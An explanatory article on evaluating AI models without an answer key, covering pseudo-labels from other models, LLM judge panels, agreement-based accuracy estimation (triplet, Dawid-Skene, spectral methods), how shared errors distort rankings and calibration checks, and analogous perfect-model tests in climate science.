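# Evaluating AI systems without ground truth, using other models' answers as pseudo-labels

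## Scoring models when there is no answer key

Evaluation without ground truth measures how well AI systems perform on questions that have no reliable answer key. Testers usually evaluate a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions whose correct answers were written down beforehand. They count how many of the model's answers match. The correct answers, or the best available independent record of them, are the ground truth. When they are missing, a tester can still give the same questions to several models and score the models against one another. A model's answer used in place of the missing correct one is called a pseudo-label.

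The idea of scoring a model against other models' answers predates language models. Search-engine researchers tried it in the early 2000s, and climate scientists use a version of it to test projections of future decades.

### Why a key can be missing

The most obvious reason a test has no answer key is that writing one takes too much expert time. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu et al., 2026) describes how mathematics tests moved in about five years from grade-school arithmetic to research problems that take experts days to solve. At two working days each, one expert would need more than two years to write a key for 300 such problems.

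Spending more money stops helping once the task is too hard for the graders. Marro and colleagues call this the "post-comprehension regime", in which people may be unable to write questions hard enough to separate the best models, verify a proposed reference answer, judge a long answer as a whole, or tell a hard question from an ambiguous one. *Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" as an example of a question no expert can answer.

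*UQ* (2025) introduces a benchmark made entirely of unsolved questions. It uses models to check answers, mainly to rule out false ones, and acknowledges that these checkers are often wrong. To compare different ways of checking, *UQ* had to use Humanity's Last Exam, a test of similar difficulty that has an answer key. Much of the research on this subject also tests methods on questions with known answers, which are hidden from the method and used only at the end to score it.

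Some questions have no answer key because the outcome has not happened yet. A tester who scores forecasters of next year's election against pseudo-labels today can check those scores once the result is known. For climate projections for 2090, that check will come too late for anyone choosing between models now.

Some tasks have no single right answer. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) studied which sentences people highlight in web documents, using 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own reasons. The most capable models agreed with each other 4.4 times as much as two readers did. As capability increased, models' agreement with readers levelled off at about the level of agreement between two readers.

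A low score against pseudo-labels means different things in different tasks. If a model disagrees with the pseudo-label on a mathematics problem, at least one of them is wrong, because the problem has a correct answer even if nobody knows it. A forecast also has a correct answer, which will become known on a particular date. Choosing which sentences to highlight in a text has no correct answer. A model that matches the other models on this task is typical of them, and the closest thing to ground truth is a record of which sentences people chose.

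### Judges and panels

Exact matching works for multiple-choice letters but not for essays or proofs, so testers often grade those with an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers. They can also use a panel of several judges and combine the verdicts, usually by vote. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of early-grade literacy knowledge in English and Kiswahili, three judges grade the short answers. All three agreed on 97.0% of the Kiswahili answers and 92.1% of the English ones, and a two-to-one majority settled the rest.

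A judge without an answer key has to be able to work out the answer itself, rather than just compare a response with the key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges with and without the key on 4,530 machine-written answers to numerical questions about perovskite solar cells, for which the correct values could be computed. Withholding the key reduced the judges' reliability far more than swapping one judge for another did, and neither of the two smaller open-weight judges (8 and 14 billion parameters) could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones without it.

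A judge's verdict is also a pseudo-label when the judge has no answer key. Yuan and colleagues point out that because verdicts come from a short list, such as pass and fail, a tester can compare judges by their agreement even when the answers being judged are free text.

### Two ways to hold a model out

Every model answers every question. In each round, the tester then holds out one model and does two things with it.

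In the **single-reference** design, the tester holds out one model, uses its answers as pseudo-labels, and scores every other model by the share of its answers that match. The tester can repeat this with each model as the reference. Yuan and colleagues proved that these scores rank the other models correctly if there are unlimited questions, the reference does better than guessing, and its predictions are independent of the other models'. Real models do not meet these conditions, so the team used every model as a reference and combined the results.

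Climate scientists call the same design a model-as-truth or "perfect model" experiment. As Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, researchers remove one climate model from the collection, treat its output as observations, adjust the remaining models to fit its historical period, and test how well they predict its twenty-first century. *Quantifying uncertainty in climate projections with conformal ensembles* (2024) did this with 20 to 31 model runs, depending on the climate variable, to measure how often the uncertainty ranges built from the other runs contained the held-out run. In machine learning, *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (2021) drew a model at random from an ensemble and used its answers as "fake labels".

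In the **consensus-reference** design, the tester holds out one model, combines the other models' answers into a pseudo-label by majority vote or averaging, and compares the held-out model's answer with it. The tester repeats this for each model. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, used this design to choose the models for its own construction. It ran six models on reviews of 180 papers: DeepSeek's R1 and V3, the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 in its full and Mini versions. There was no answer key for steps such as splitting a review into separate opinions, so the benchmark used the consensus of five models as a "pseudo-ground truth" for the sixth and ranked the six on each step.

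Their yes-or-no steps departed from the design, because the label was whatever at least four of all six models chose, with half credit for a three-three tie. Each model therefore helped set the label it was scored against. In a group of three, for example, if two models split between A and B and the third model's vote also counts, the third breaks the tie and matches the consensus whichever answer it chose.

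### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Testers use these comparisons for three purposes, and a method can serve one of them well while failing at another.

A model's agreement with the majority answer from several models can be used to estimate its accuracy. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, had the chat versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini report which way each letter E on an eye chart was pointing. Each model ran in a fast mode and a thinking mode, giving eight combinations, but the researchers did not log exact model versions at every session. In fast mode, all four models gave the same direction for only 31.8% of letters, and at least three agreed on 68.9%. Yet agreement with the pooled majority was very close to true accuracy: 97.2% against 97.0% for GPT in fast mode, 67.7% against 64.1% for Grok, and 44.2%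 against 43.0% for Gemini. Every combination had contributed to the majority it was compared with, and Wasif and colleagues say that leaving the scored model out would widen the gaps.

Agreement rates are usually poor estimates of accuracy. On the precalculus problems in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo was right 40.0% of the time, but its average agreement with the group of 16 models, including its own repeated attempts, was 12.2%. The weakest model, Baichuan-7B, was right 0.9% of the time and had an average agreement of 4.2%. The agreement rates still ranked the strongest model first and the weakest last, but calculating actual accuracy from them takes further assumptions and some algebra.

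Ranking models requires only getting their order right. The usual check is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. If a method swaps the last two of four models and gets the rest right, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8. A ranking can be good even when the individual marks are unreliable. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction-following, the judges GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B put the top five of 14 models in the same order, but agreement between judges on single items was only moderate. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 94.5% of judged items, but about 90% of items pass under any judge, so two judges would agree on roughly 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved, was 0.64 for that pair.

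Checking calibration means comparing how sure a model is with how often it is right. There are two common measures:

- The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A model that gives its answer 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower is better.
- Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If a model states 90% on 50 answers and gets 40 right, then states 60% on another 50 and gets 30 right, the gaps are 10 points and zero, and the error is 5 points. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses ten groups of equal width.

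Calibration is a poor measure of ability. A model that is right 55% of the time and whose confidence is always 55% has an expected calibration error of zero.

### Four models and one question

Four models answer a question with two options. Models 1, 2 and 3 answer B, and Model 4 answers A. The table shows the marks under each design and how many of them are true in each case.

| Design | Marks recorded | True marks if B is right | True marks if A is right |
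|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference, Model 1 held out | Models 2 and 3 right, Model 4 wrong | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Single reference, Model 4 held out | Models 1, 2 and 3 wrong | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Consensus reference, each model held out in turn | Models 1, 2 and 3 right, Model 4 wrong | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

With the consensus reference, the tester scores each model against the majority vote of the other three. Models 1, 2 and 3 answer B, and Model 4 answers A. When the tester holds out any of the first three, two of the remaining models vote B and one votes A, so the pseudo-label is B and the tester marks the held-out model right. When the tester holds out Model 4, the others all vote B, so the tester marks it wrong. These four marks are accurate if B is the correct answer. If the answer is A, they are all inaccurate, and the only model that answered correctly is the only one marked wrong.

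With a single reference, the scores depend on which model is held out as the reference. Rotating through all four references gives Models 1, 2 and 3 two matches out of three each, and Model 4 none. If B is right, this ranking is correct, but the first three models score too low because they deserved full marks. If A is right, Model 4 is the best model but ranks last.

A wrong consensus also distorts measures of confidence. Suppose Model 4 gave A a probability of 90%, but the consensus is a different answer. Its Brier score against the consensus is 0.81 on this question, which looks like gross overconfidence. If A is correct, its true score is 0.01.

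The marks in the table are the same whichever answer is correct, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answer. Adding more questions helps only to the extent that the models err on different ones.

### Shared knowledge and shared error

Agreement between competent models should be informative because they all describe the same world. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that climate models ought to agree wherever observations constrain the physics. For language models, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across model families was better than repeated answers from a single model at selecting correct answers from a pool of candidates. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the advantage was 20 percentage points when DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the candidates. The paper attributes this advantage to errors that different families do not share.

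A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), the majority vote was right on 57.8% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and the best single model was right on 62.5%. So on at least 4.7% of the problems, that model was right and the vote was wrong, and a tester using the vote as an answer key would have marked those correct answers wrong.

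Search engines showed the same pattern two decades ago. Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan ranked retrieval systems by pooling the documents that the systems returned and labelling some of the pool relevant at random. The ranking correlated with human assessments, except that it placed the best systems among the poor ones. In 2003 Aslam and Savell showed, in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems*, that measuring how much each system's results overlapped with the other systems' results gave nearly the same scores. They concluded that the random-labelling method measured "popularity" and penalised the best systems for returning different documents. LLM judges may show a related effect. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that, across 32 models, judges agreed less about the higher-scoring ones (a correlation of −0.51).

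When a model disagrees with the majority, it is not always clear which is wrong. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) had 18 models grade about 6,000 pieces of students' programming work. Claude Haiku 3.5 came closest to the teachers' grades, with an agreement coefficient of 0.470, where 1 is perfect, but ranked second to last in agreement with the most common grade among the 18 models. It may have scored poorly for being right, like Model 4 in the example. But the teachers were much more generous than any of the models, and Haiku was the most generous model, so it may have matched them more through leniency than through insight. The paper acknowledges that the teachers' grades could be the faulty ones.

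A high score against other models' answers is weaker evidence than the same score against an answer key, because models can share errors. Climate models, for example, have shared biases that make them resemble each other more than they resemble the observations. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore treat success in a model-as-truth experiment as "necessary but not sufficient" for skill at predicting the real climate.

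## What can be proved from agreement alone

Under the right assumptions, a tester can calculate the accuracy of each of three models from how often each pair agrees alone. The main assumption is conditional independence: given the true answer to a question, learning that one model is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. When this assumption fails, the same calculation can rank the best model last, and the tester may be unable to detect the failure from the models' answers.

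### Three models on yes/no questions

Let aᵢ be the share of yes/no questions that model i answers correctly. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. If their errors are independent, models i and j agree at the rate

aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ).

Rescaling makes this simpler. Let uᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that flips a coin. Let cᵢⱼ be twice the agreement rate minus 1. Multiplying out gives cᵢⱼ = uᵢuⱼ.

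Two models are not enough, because they give one equation with two unknowns. An agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but it also fits 1.0 and 0.74. A third model brings the total to three equations and three unknowns, and the solution for model 1 is

u₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃,

with matching formulas for the other two. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, use this "triplet method" to estimate how reliable noisy labelling sources are before combining them into training data.

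Suppose the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the u values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Models 1 and 2 then agree on 74% of questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. A tester who sees only those three rates computes c values of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For model 1, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so model 1's accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 for models 2 and 3.

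The square root could also be −0.8. Models with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 agree with one another exactly as often as models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because reversing every answer leaves every agreement unchanged. The signs of the c values show which models are on the same side of chance, but not which side that is. The tester settles this by assuming that most of the models beat chance, which is usually reasonable, but not for trick questions that most models get wrong. On those questions, the method would report accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for models whose true accuracies were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and would rank the best of them last.

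Hard questions cause a second problem. If three models are each right 55% of the time, each pair should agree on 50.5% of questions, against 50% for pure guessing. With 1,000 questions, sampling noise moves an agreement rate by about 1.6 points, which hides the half-point difference. The theorem holds with unlimited questions, but when models are near chance, a usable estimate requires a great many.

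Medical statisticians faced the two-model version of this problem when evaluating diagnostic tests for diseases that had no definitive test. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) adapts their solutions. Two classifiers on one dataset produce four counts (both yes, both no, and the two kinds of disagreement), but there are five unknowns: each classifier's accuracy on true yeses and on true noes, plus the share of true yeses. Evans supplies the missing information with prior beliefs based on the classifiers' earlier record on labelled data. Hui and Walter (1980) instead add a second dataset with a different share of true yeses and assume that each classifier is as accurate on it as on the first. With either method, Evans advises choosing two classifiers that work on different principles, so that they do not err for the same reasons.

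### When two of the models share errors

Suppose the accuracies are still 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but models 2 and 3 make some of the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6% of questions (0.2 × 0.3). If both are instead wrong on 15%, and model 1's errors remain independent of theirs, models 2 and 3 agree on 80% of questions instead of 62%. The other two agreement rates do not change.

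| Model | True accuracy | Estimate, independent errors | Mean agreement, independent errors | Estimate, shared errors | Mean agreement, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The best model, model 1, now ranks last because models 2 and 3 share errors, which increases their agreement with each other. That agreement is in the numerator of their own estimates and the denominator of model 1's, so sharing errors raises their estimates and lowers model 1's.

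Averaging each model's agreement with the other two also puts model 1 last. For three models that all beat chance, averaging and the algebra always produce the same order, because both place model 1 above model 2 exactly when model 1 agrees with model 3 more often than model 2 does. The algebra converts agreement rates into accuracies, but if averaging ranks the models wrongly, the algebra does too.

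Much less sharing of errors is enough to change the ranking. Model 2 overtakes model 1 once models 2 and 3 are both wrong on more than 8% of questions, which is only two percentage points above the rate expected if their errors were independent. At 8%, their error correlation (the correlation between their right-or-wrong records) is about 0.11. Model 3 also passes model 1 once models 2 and 3 are both wrong on more than 12% of questions.

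Adding models helps if only a few pairs share errors. With four models whose errors are independent, c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ must all be equal. If a fourth model with an accuracy of 0.75 and independent errors is added to the example, the three products are 0.096, 0.096 and 0.24, so the tester knows that the four models' errors are not all independent. But the tester can't tell whether models 2 and 3 share errors or models 1 and 4 do. Both explanations fit the agreement rates equally well, and the second gives accuracies of about 0.75, 0.97, 0.82 and 0.66 for models 1 to 4.

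With more models, a single pair that shares errors is easier to isolate. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute each source's accuracy from every triplet that includes it and take the median. With ten models, each one belongs to 36 triplets. If models 2 and 3 are the only such pair, they affect eight of model 2's triplets and one of model 1's, too few to distort either median. In a case study on building datasets, the labels made from unlabelled data had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 64.81. Taking the median raised it to 68.12, and using the same number of labelled examples gave 71.79.

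Taking the median of the triplet estimates does not help when every pair of models shares errors. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time, and every pair is wrong together on 12% of questions instead of the 4% expected if errors were independent. Every pair then agrees on 84% of questions, and every triplet gives the same accuracy estimate of about 91%. All the consistency checks pass, regardless of the number of models.

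### Dawid and Skene's model

The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the best-known method for this problem in 1979. It handles any number of possible answers and lets a model's accuracy vary with the true answer. Each model has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability that it answers j when the truth is i. The method estimates these tables and how common each true answer is by searching for the values that make the observed answers most probable, assuming that all the models err independently given the truth.

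If the tester knew the true answers, filling in the tables would be simple counting. If the tester knew the tables, finding the probable answers would be a simple application of Bayes' rule. Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between the two, as Jung and Lease (2012) describe in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*:

1. Start with a guess at each true answer, such as the majority vote.
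2. Treat those guesses as correct, and count how often each model gives each answer to each kind of question.
3. Use the resulting error rates to recalculate how probable each possible answer is for each question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The result is a weighted vote. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time answers yes, two models that are right 60% of the time answer no, and yes and no are equally common as correct answers. The evidence for yes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the evidence for no is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of yes is therefore 80%, even though most of the models answered no.

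When models share errors, the weighting can make the inferred answer key less accurate. In the three-model example above, a balanced version of Dawid and Skene's model reproduces every observed pattern of agreement exactly, with estimated accuracies of 0.75, 0.97 and 0.82, so the tester cannot tell from the fit that anything is wrong. These estimates give model 2 more weight than the other two combined, so the inferred answer key is identical to model 2's answers, which are right 80% of the time. An unweighted majority vote would have been right 83% of the time, and model 1 alone 90%.

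EM is also guaranteed to find only a local maximum, a solution that small changes can't improve but that may not be the best one (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014, *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*). In a test on ten classifiers from a 2011 information-retrieval competition, Jung and Lease found that a simpler method was typically as effective as EM and significantly better than scoring against the majority vote. They built 1,000 answer keys by taking each item's label from a randomly chosen classifier, then averaged each classifier's score across the keys.

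### The spectral method

Besides conditional independence, the three-model formula assumes that each model is equally accurate when the true answer is yes and when it is no. Suppose half of the true answers are yes, and three models say yes to all of those, but each also independently says yes to 40% of the others. Each model is right 80% of the time, but any two agree on 76% of questions, so the formula puts their accuracy at 86%. All their mistakes fall on the same half of the questions, which raises agreement even though they err independently within that half.

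Jaffe and colleagues deal with this by using covariance, which removes the agreement that comes merely from two models both saying yes often. They count yes as +1 and no as −1. A model's balanced accuracy, π, is the average of its accuracy on true yeses and its accuracy on true noes. Write b for the share of true yeses minus the share of true noes. If models i and j err independently given the truth, the covariance of their answers is

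(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1).

In a table of these covariances, each off-diagonal entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. This structure is called rank one, and a standard spectral calculation recovers the row numbers. In the example, the average product of two models' answers is 0.52 and each model's average answer is 0.4, so the covariance is 0.52 − 0.16 = 0.36. Its square root, 0.6, gives a balanced accuracy of 80%. Combining that with the average answer of 0.4 gives an accuracy of 100% on true yeses and 60% on true noes.

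This calculation requires b, the balance of true answers. Epidemiologists often know b because they know how common a disease is. When b is unknown, Jaffe and colleagues estimate it either from how three models' answers vary together or by trying possible values and keeping the one that makes the data most likely. The basic method assumes independence only within pairs of models. The first way of estimating b assumes it within every group of three, and the second assumes it among all the models at once. All versions also assume that the questions are a random sample and that more than half of the models beat chance. Under these assumptions, Jaffe and colleagues proved that the estimates converge on the true values, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of questions.

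With more than two possible answers, the method can treat each answer as a separate yes/no question. This gives the probability that a model is right when a given answer is the true one. But Jaffe and colleagues proved that these pairwise statistics aren't, in general, enough to determine which wrong answers a model gives.

In one experiment, ten classifiers had to identify high-energy gamma rays among 19,000 telescope records. A vote weighted by the spectral estimates was significantly more accurate than a simple majority vote. However, each classifier had learned from its own random set of 200 records, so independent errors are more plausible here than among language models, which learn from much of the same text.

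### Agreement rates and logical rules

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, tried to loosen the independence assumption. Whether or not errors are independent, two models agree on a yes/no question at the rate 1 − eᵢ − eⱼ + 2eᵢⱼ, where eᵢ and eⱼ are their error rates and eᵢⱼ is how often both are wrong. Without the independence assumption, the joint error rates are also unknown, so many solutions fit the same agreement rates. The method chooses the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as possible. On two real datasets, its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies.

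Preferring nearly independent errors is a weaker condition than requiring independence, but it doesn't help in the three-model example. The wrong accuracies there fit the data with fully independent errors, so the method would prefer them to the true ones. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) makes the underlying objection that the correlation between two classifiers' errors is a separate variable with no algebraic relation to their error rates.

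Another paper called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) also uses known relations between the categories being predicted. One application was NELL, a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "city", "animal" and "cat". Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one of them is wrong. Every cat is an animal, so a classifier that accepts a phrase as a cat contradicts one that rejects it as an animal. The method gives each rule a weight and finds the error rates and true categories that best satisfy the rules overall. On four datasets, its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies.

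These rules can also help rule out reversed answers. Without them, swapping every true answer and replacing every error rate with its complement leaves the observed agreement unchanged. A rule such as "nothing is both a city and an animal" may fail once the answers are swapped, which rules out the reversed solution. Where the rules don't exclude that solution, the method adds a weak assumption that classifiers are usually right.

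Checking answers against logical rules detects only errors that break those rules. If every classifier calls a lizard an insect and puts it in no other category, the answers are consistent, so the method doesn't detect the error.

### When agreement equals accuracy

Sometimes a model's agreement with a reference matches its accuracy even though the reference is poor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, worked out exactly when. If the tested model is wrong at rate e and the reference at rate r, then on yes/no questions

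accuracy − agreement = r(1 − 2e) − 2 × covariance,

where the covariance is how much more often the two are wrong together than independent errors would produce.

The lemma is easier to follow by looking at the questions that the reference gets wrong. On these questions, the tester wrongly marks the tested model down for a correct answer and wrongly gives it credit for making the same mistake as the reference. These errors cancel when the tested model is right on exactly half of these questions. In the paper's four-question example, the model and the reference each get two right. The model repeats one of the reference's two mistakes and answers the other question correctly, so agreement and accuracy are both 50%.

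When errors are independent, agreement underestimates a good model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time agrees with an independent reference that is right 80% of the time on only 74% of questions. For agreement to reach 90%, the reference would have to share every one of the model's errors. So a close match between agreement and accuracy on some test set doesn't show that the reference is accurate, or that its errors are independent. The reference's errors lower agreement and shared errors raise it, so the two effects may have cancelled on that test set and may not cancel on the next. With more than two options, two wrong answers can differ, and the equation becomes a pair of bounds.

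Chen, Liu and colleagues proved a second condition. Agreement with an ensemble equals accuracy if the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that when 70% of its members support the model's answer, the answer is right 70% of the time. Checking calibration directly requires an answer key.

One practical method trains an ensemble of reference models to disagree with the tested model where it is probably wrong. It works if the ensemble is right wherever the tested model is right, and either right or divided wherever the tested model is wrong. On photographs from wildlife cameras, its estimates of a standard image classifier's accuracy were off by an average of 1.5 points with one way of training the ensemble and 3.5 with the other, compared with 11.9 for the best earlier method tested. The method requires labelled training data from a related task and the ability to train new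 models.

### Errors that leave no trace

The proofs above show that agreement determines accuracy if errors are independent, but a tester cannot in general confirm independence from the same answers. In the three-model example, accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with shared errors produce exactly the same agreement patterns as accuracies of 0.75, 0.97 and 0.82 with independent errors. More questions without known answers would not distinguish the two cases, but fifty with known answers probably would, because model 2 should get about 40 of them right in the first case and about 49 in the second.

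In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) prove a general version of this for pairs of opposite claims, such as the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, and two models judge each claim separately. A "shared flip" occurs when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Swapping which claim is true would make both models correct without changing any verdict, so no statistic computed from the verdicts alone can reveal how often shared flips happen.

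When two models both accept a pair of contradictory claims, each has certainly made an error, so counting these cases gives a lower bound on shared error. The only guaranteed upper bound is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which is usually too high to be useful.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether Dawid and Skene's method could give a better upper bound on false agreement, which occurs when two models accept the same false claim. Two models can't both accept false claims more often than either one does alone, so the smaller of their estimated error rates should be a ceiling on false agreement. The test used open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Measured false agreement exceeded the estimated ceiling for 51 of 78 pairs of models on claims about the sentiment of film reviews, 39 of 105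 pairs on a test of whether one passage implies another, and 9 of 105 pairs on simple factual statements. This is probably because the method counts agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true.

The same limit applies when LLM judges give numerical scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each judge's score as the true quality of the answer plus that judge's error. Adding any amount to an answer's quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, if every judge overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab conclude that an error common to all the judges can't be identified from the scores without an outside standard of quality or a further assumption. Conditional independence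 is one such assumption.

Low disagreement among judges is weak evidence that a panel is accurate. Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a part shared by all the judges and a part specific to that judge. Averaging the scores shrinks the individual parts but does not change the shared part, while disagreement reflects only the individual parts. For example, one panel of nine judges might have a shared error with a variance of 1 and individual errors with a variance of 0.1, while a second panel of nine has no shared error and individual errors with a variance of 1. By Afrin and Shihab's formulas, the second panel's judges disagree ten times as much, but the error variance of its average score is about one ninth of the first panel's.

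## Checking calibration against a held-out model

A tester can use a held-out model to check other models' confidence as well as their answers, by adding stated probabilities to the single-reference design. The tester groups each remaining model's answers by stated confidence, such as 90–100% and 80–90%, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that match the held-out model's. The tester then repeats the process with each model held out in turn.

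This check calculates expected calibration error in the usual way, but with a held-out model's answers in place of a real answer key. It therefore measures how well a model's confidence predicts whether another member of the same ensemble will give the same answer. If a model is 80% confident on each of 200 questions, it passes when the held-out model gives the same answer to about 160 of them. Passing does not show that those 160 answers are correct or that the other 40 are wrong.

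### How a calibrated model can fail and an overconfident one can pass

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. The tester checks it against a reference model that is right 90% of the time and errs independently. The two agree on 86% of questions (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10), so the reference's mistakes alone make the model look overconfident by nine points.

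Another model also gives 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. The reference model it is checked against is right wherever the model is right, and repeats three quarters of its mistakes. The two agree on the 80% of questions that both get right and on another 15% that both get wrong, so their agreement rate is 95%, the same as the model's confidence.

| | Calibrated model, independent reference | Overconfident model, reference with shared errors |
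|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Model's accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Reference's accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Agreement | 86% | 95% |
| Overconfidence in the held-out check | 9 points | 0 points |
| True overconfidence | 0 points | 15 points |

A developer who adjusted the calibrated model until it passed would lower its confidence from 95% to 86% and make it underconfident by nine points.

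A tester who knows how accurate an independent reference is can allow for its mistakes by calculating how often a calibrated model should agree with it at each level of confidence. If the reference is right 90% of the time, the expected agreement rate is 58% at a confidence of 60%, 74% at 80%, and 90% at 100%. The calculation needs the reference's accuracy on the questions in each confidence group. Questions that one model answers confidently are often easy for the other too, so the reference's overall accuracy may understate its accuracy on those questions.

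Knowing the reference's accuracy would also show that the model in the example is overconfident. The reference is right on 85% of questions, so even a perfect model would agree with it only 85% of the time. The two can agree 95% of the time only if they share errors.

Rotating the reference helps only if some of the references make errors independent of the model's. The overconfident model would agree with the independent reference, which is right 90% of the time, on only 74% of questions. That overstates its overconfidence, at 21 points instead of 15, but correctly places it below the calibrated model, which agrees with the same reference on 86% of questions. The tester should look at each reference's results separately, because an average of 95% and 74% hides the difference between them.

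### Perfect-model tests in climate science

Climate scientists have developed this kind of test further because they cannot wait for the outcomes they want to predict. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, they have 60 years or less of high-quality observations for most regional to global uses, and conditions in those years may differ too much from future conditions. In a perfect-model experiment, scientists treat one climate simulator as the real world and check a projection against its complete simulated future.

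*Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) used such an experiment to check stated uncertainty. Its simulators came from the fifth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP5), which collects runs from modelling centres around the world. The study excluded each simulator in turn and used only its historical surface temperatures in place of real observations. A simple model of the Earth's energy balance then generated 10,000 possible futures from those temperatures. Comparing these futures with the excluded simulator's own future shows whether the projection's errors are about as large as its stated uncertainty implies.

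These experiments can expose methods that fit the past but do not predict the future. Herger and colleagues, whose work Abramowitz and colleagues review, chose subsets of simulators to match the historical record. Subsets chosen for their average temperatures in 1956–2013 also predicted the held-out simulator's temperatures well for 2013–2100. Subsets chosen for their warming trend matched the past well, but that advantage did not carry over to the future.

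A failure in a perfect-model experiment is more informative than a failure in a held-out check on language models. The climate method first learns from the held-out simulator's own history, so its task is to predict that simulator. A language model's task is to answer questions about the world, and it can fail the check just because the reference model answered them wrongly.

The climate test is too easy when the ensemble contains models closely related to the held-out one. Modelling centres share code, and many submit several runs of one simulator that differ only in their starting conditions. If one of these runs serves as the truth while the others stay in the ensemble, a method that favours the best-fitting members will pick those others. It will then match the held-out run more closely than it could match real observations. Abramowitz and colleagues advise removing obvious duplicates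 first. They consider the test most informative when the simulators resemble one another about as much as they resemble the observations.

Removing duplicate runs may not be enough. A 2018 study by Boé, also covered in the review, found that sharing even one component, such as the ocean or the sea ice, made two simulators' results measurably more similar. A stricter test withholds a whole family of related simulators. Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues (2026) used this leave-one-family-out design in *GCMagicc v1* to test an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of full climate simulators. They trained it on 32 simulators from CMIP6, the project's sixth phase. The data include several versions of one simulator, EC-Earth3, so withholding only one would leave closely related versions in the training set.

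The family-level test measures how well the emulator performs on an unfamiliar family of simulators, but not its real-world accuracy. To check that, Meinshausen and colleagues also compared the emulator with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that draws on observations. A tester of language models could run a similar family-level test by withholding all of one developer's models together, since related models tend to share errors.

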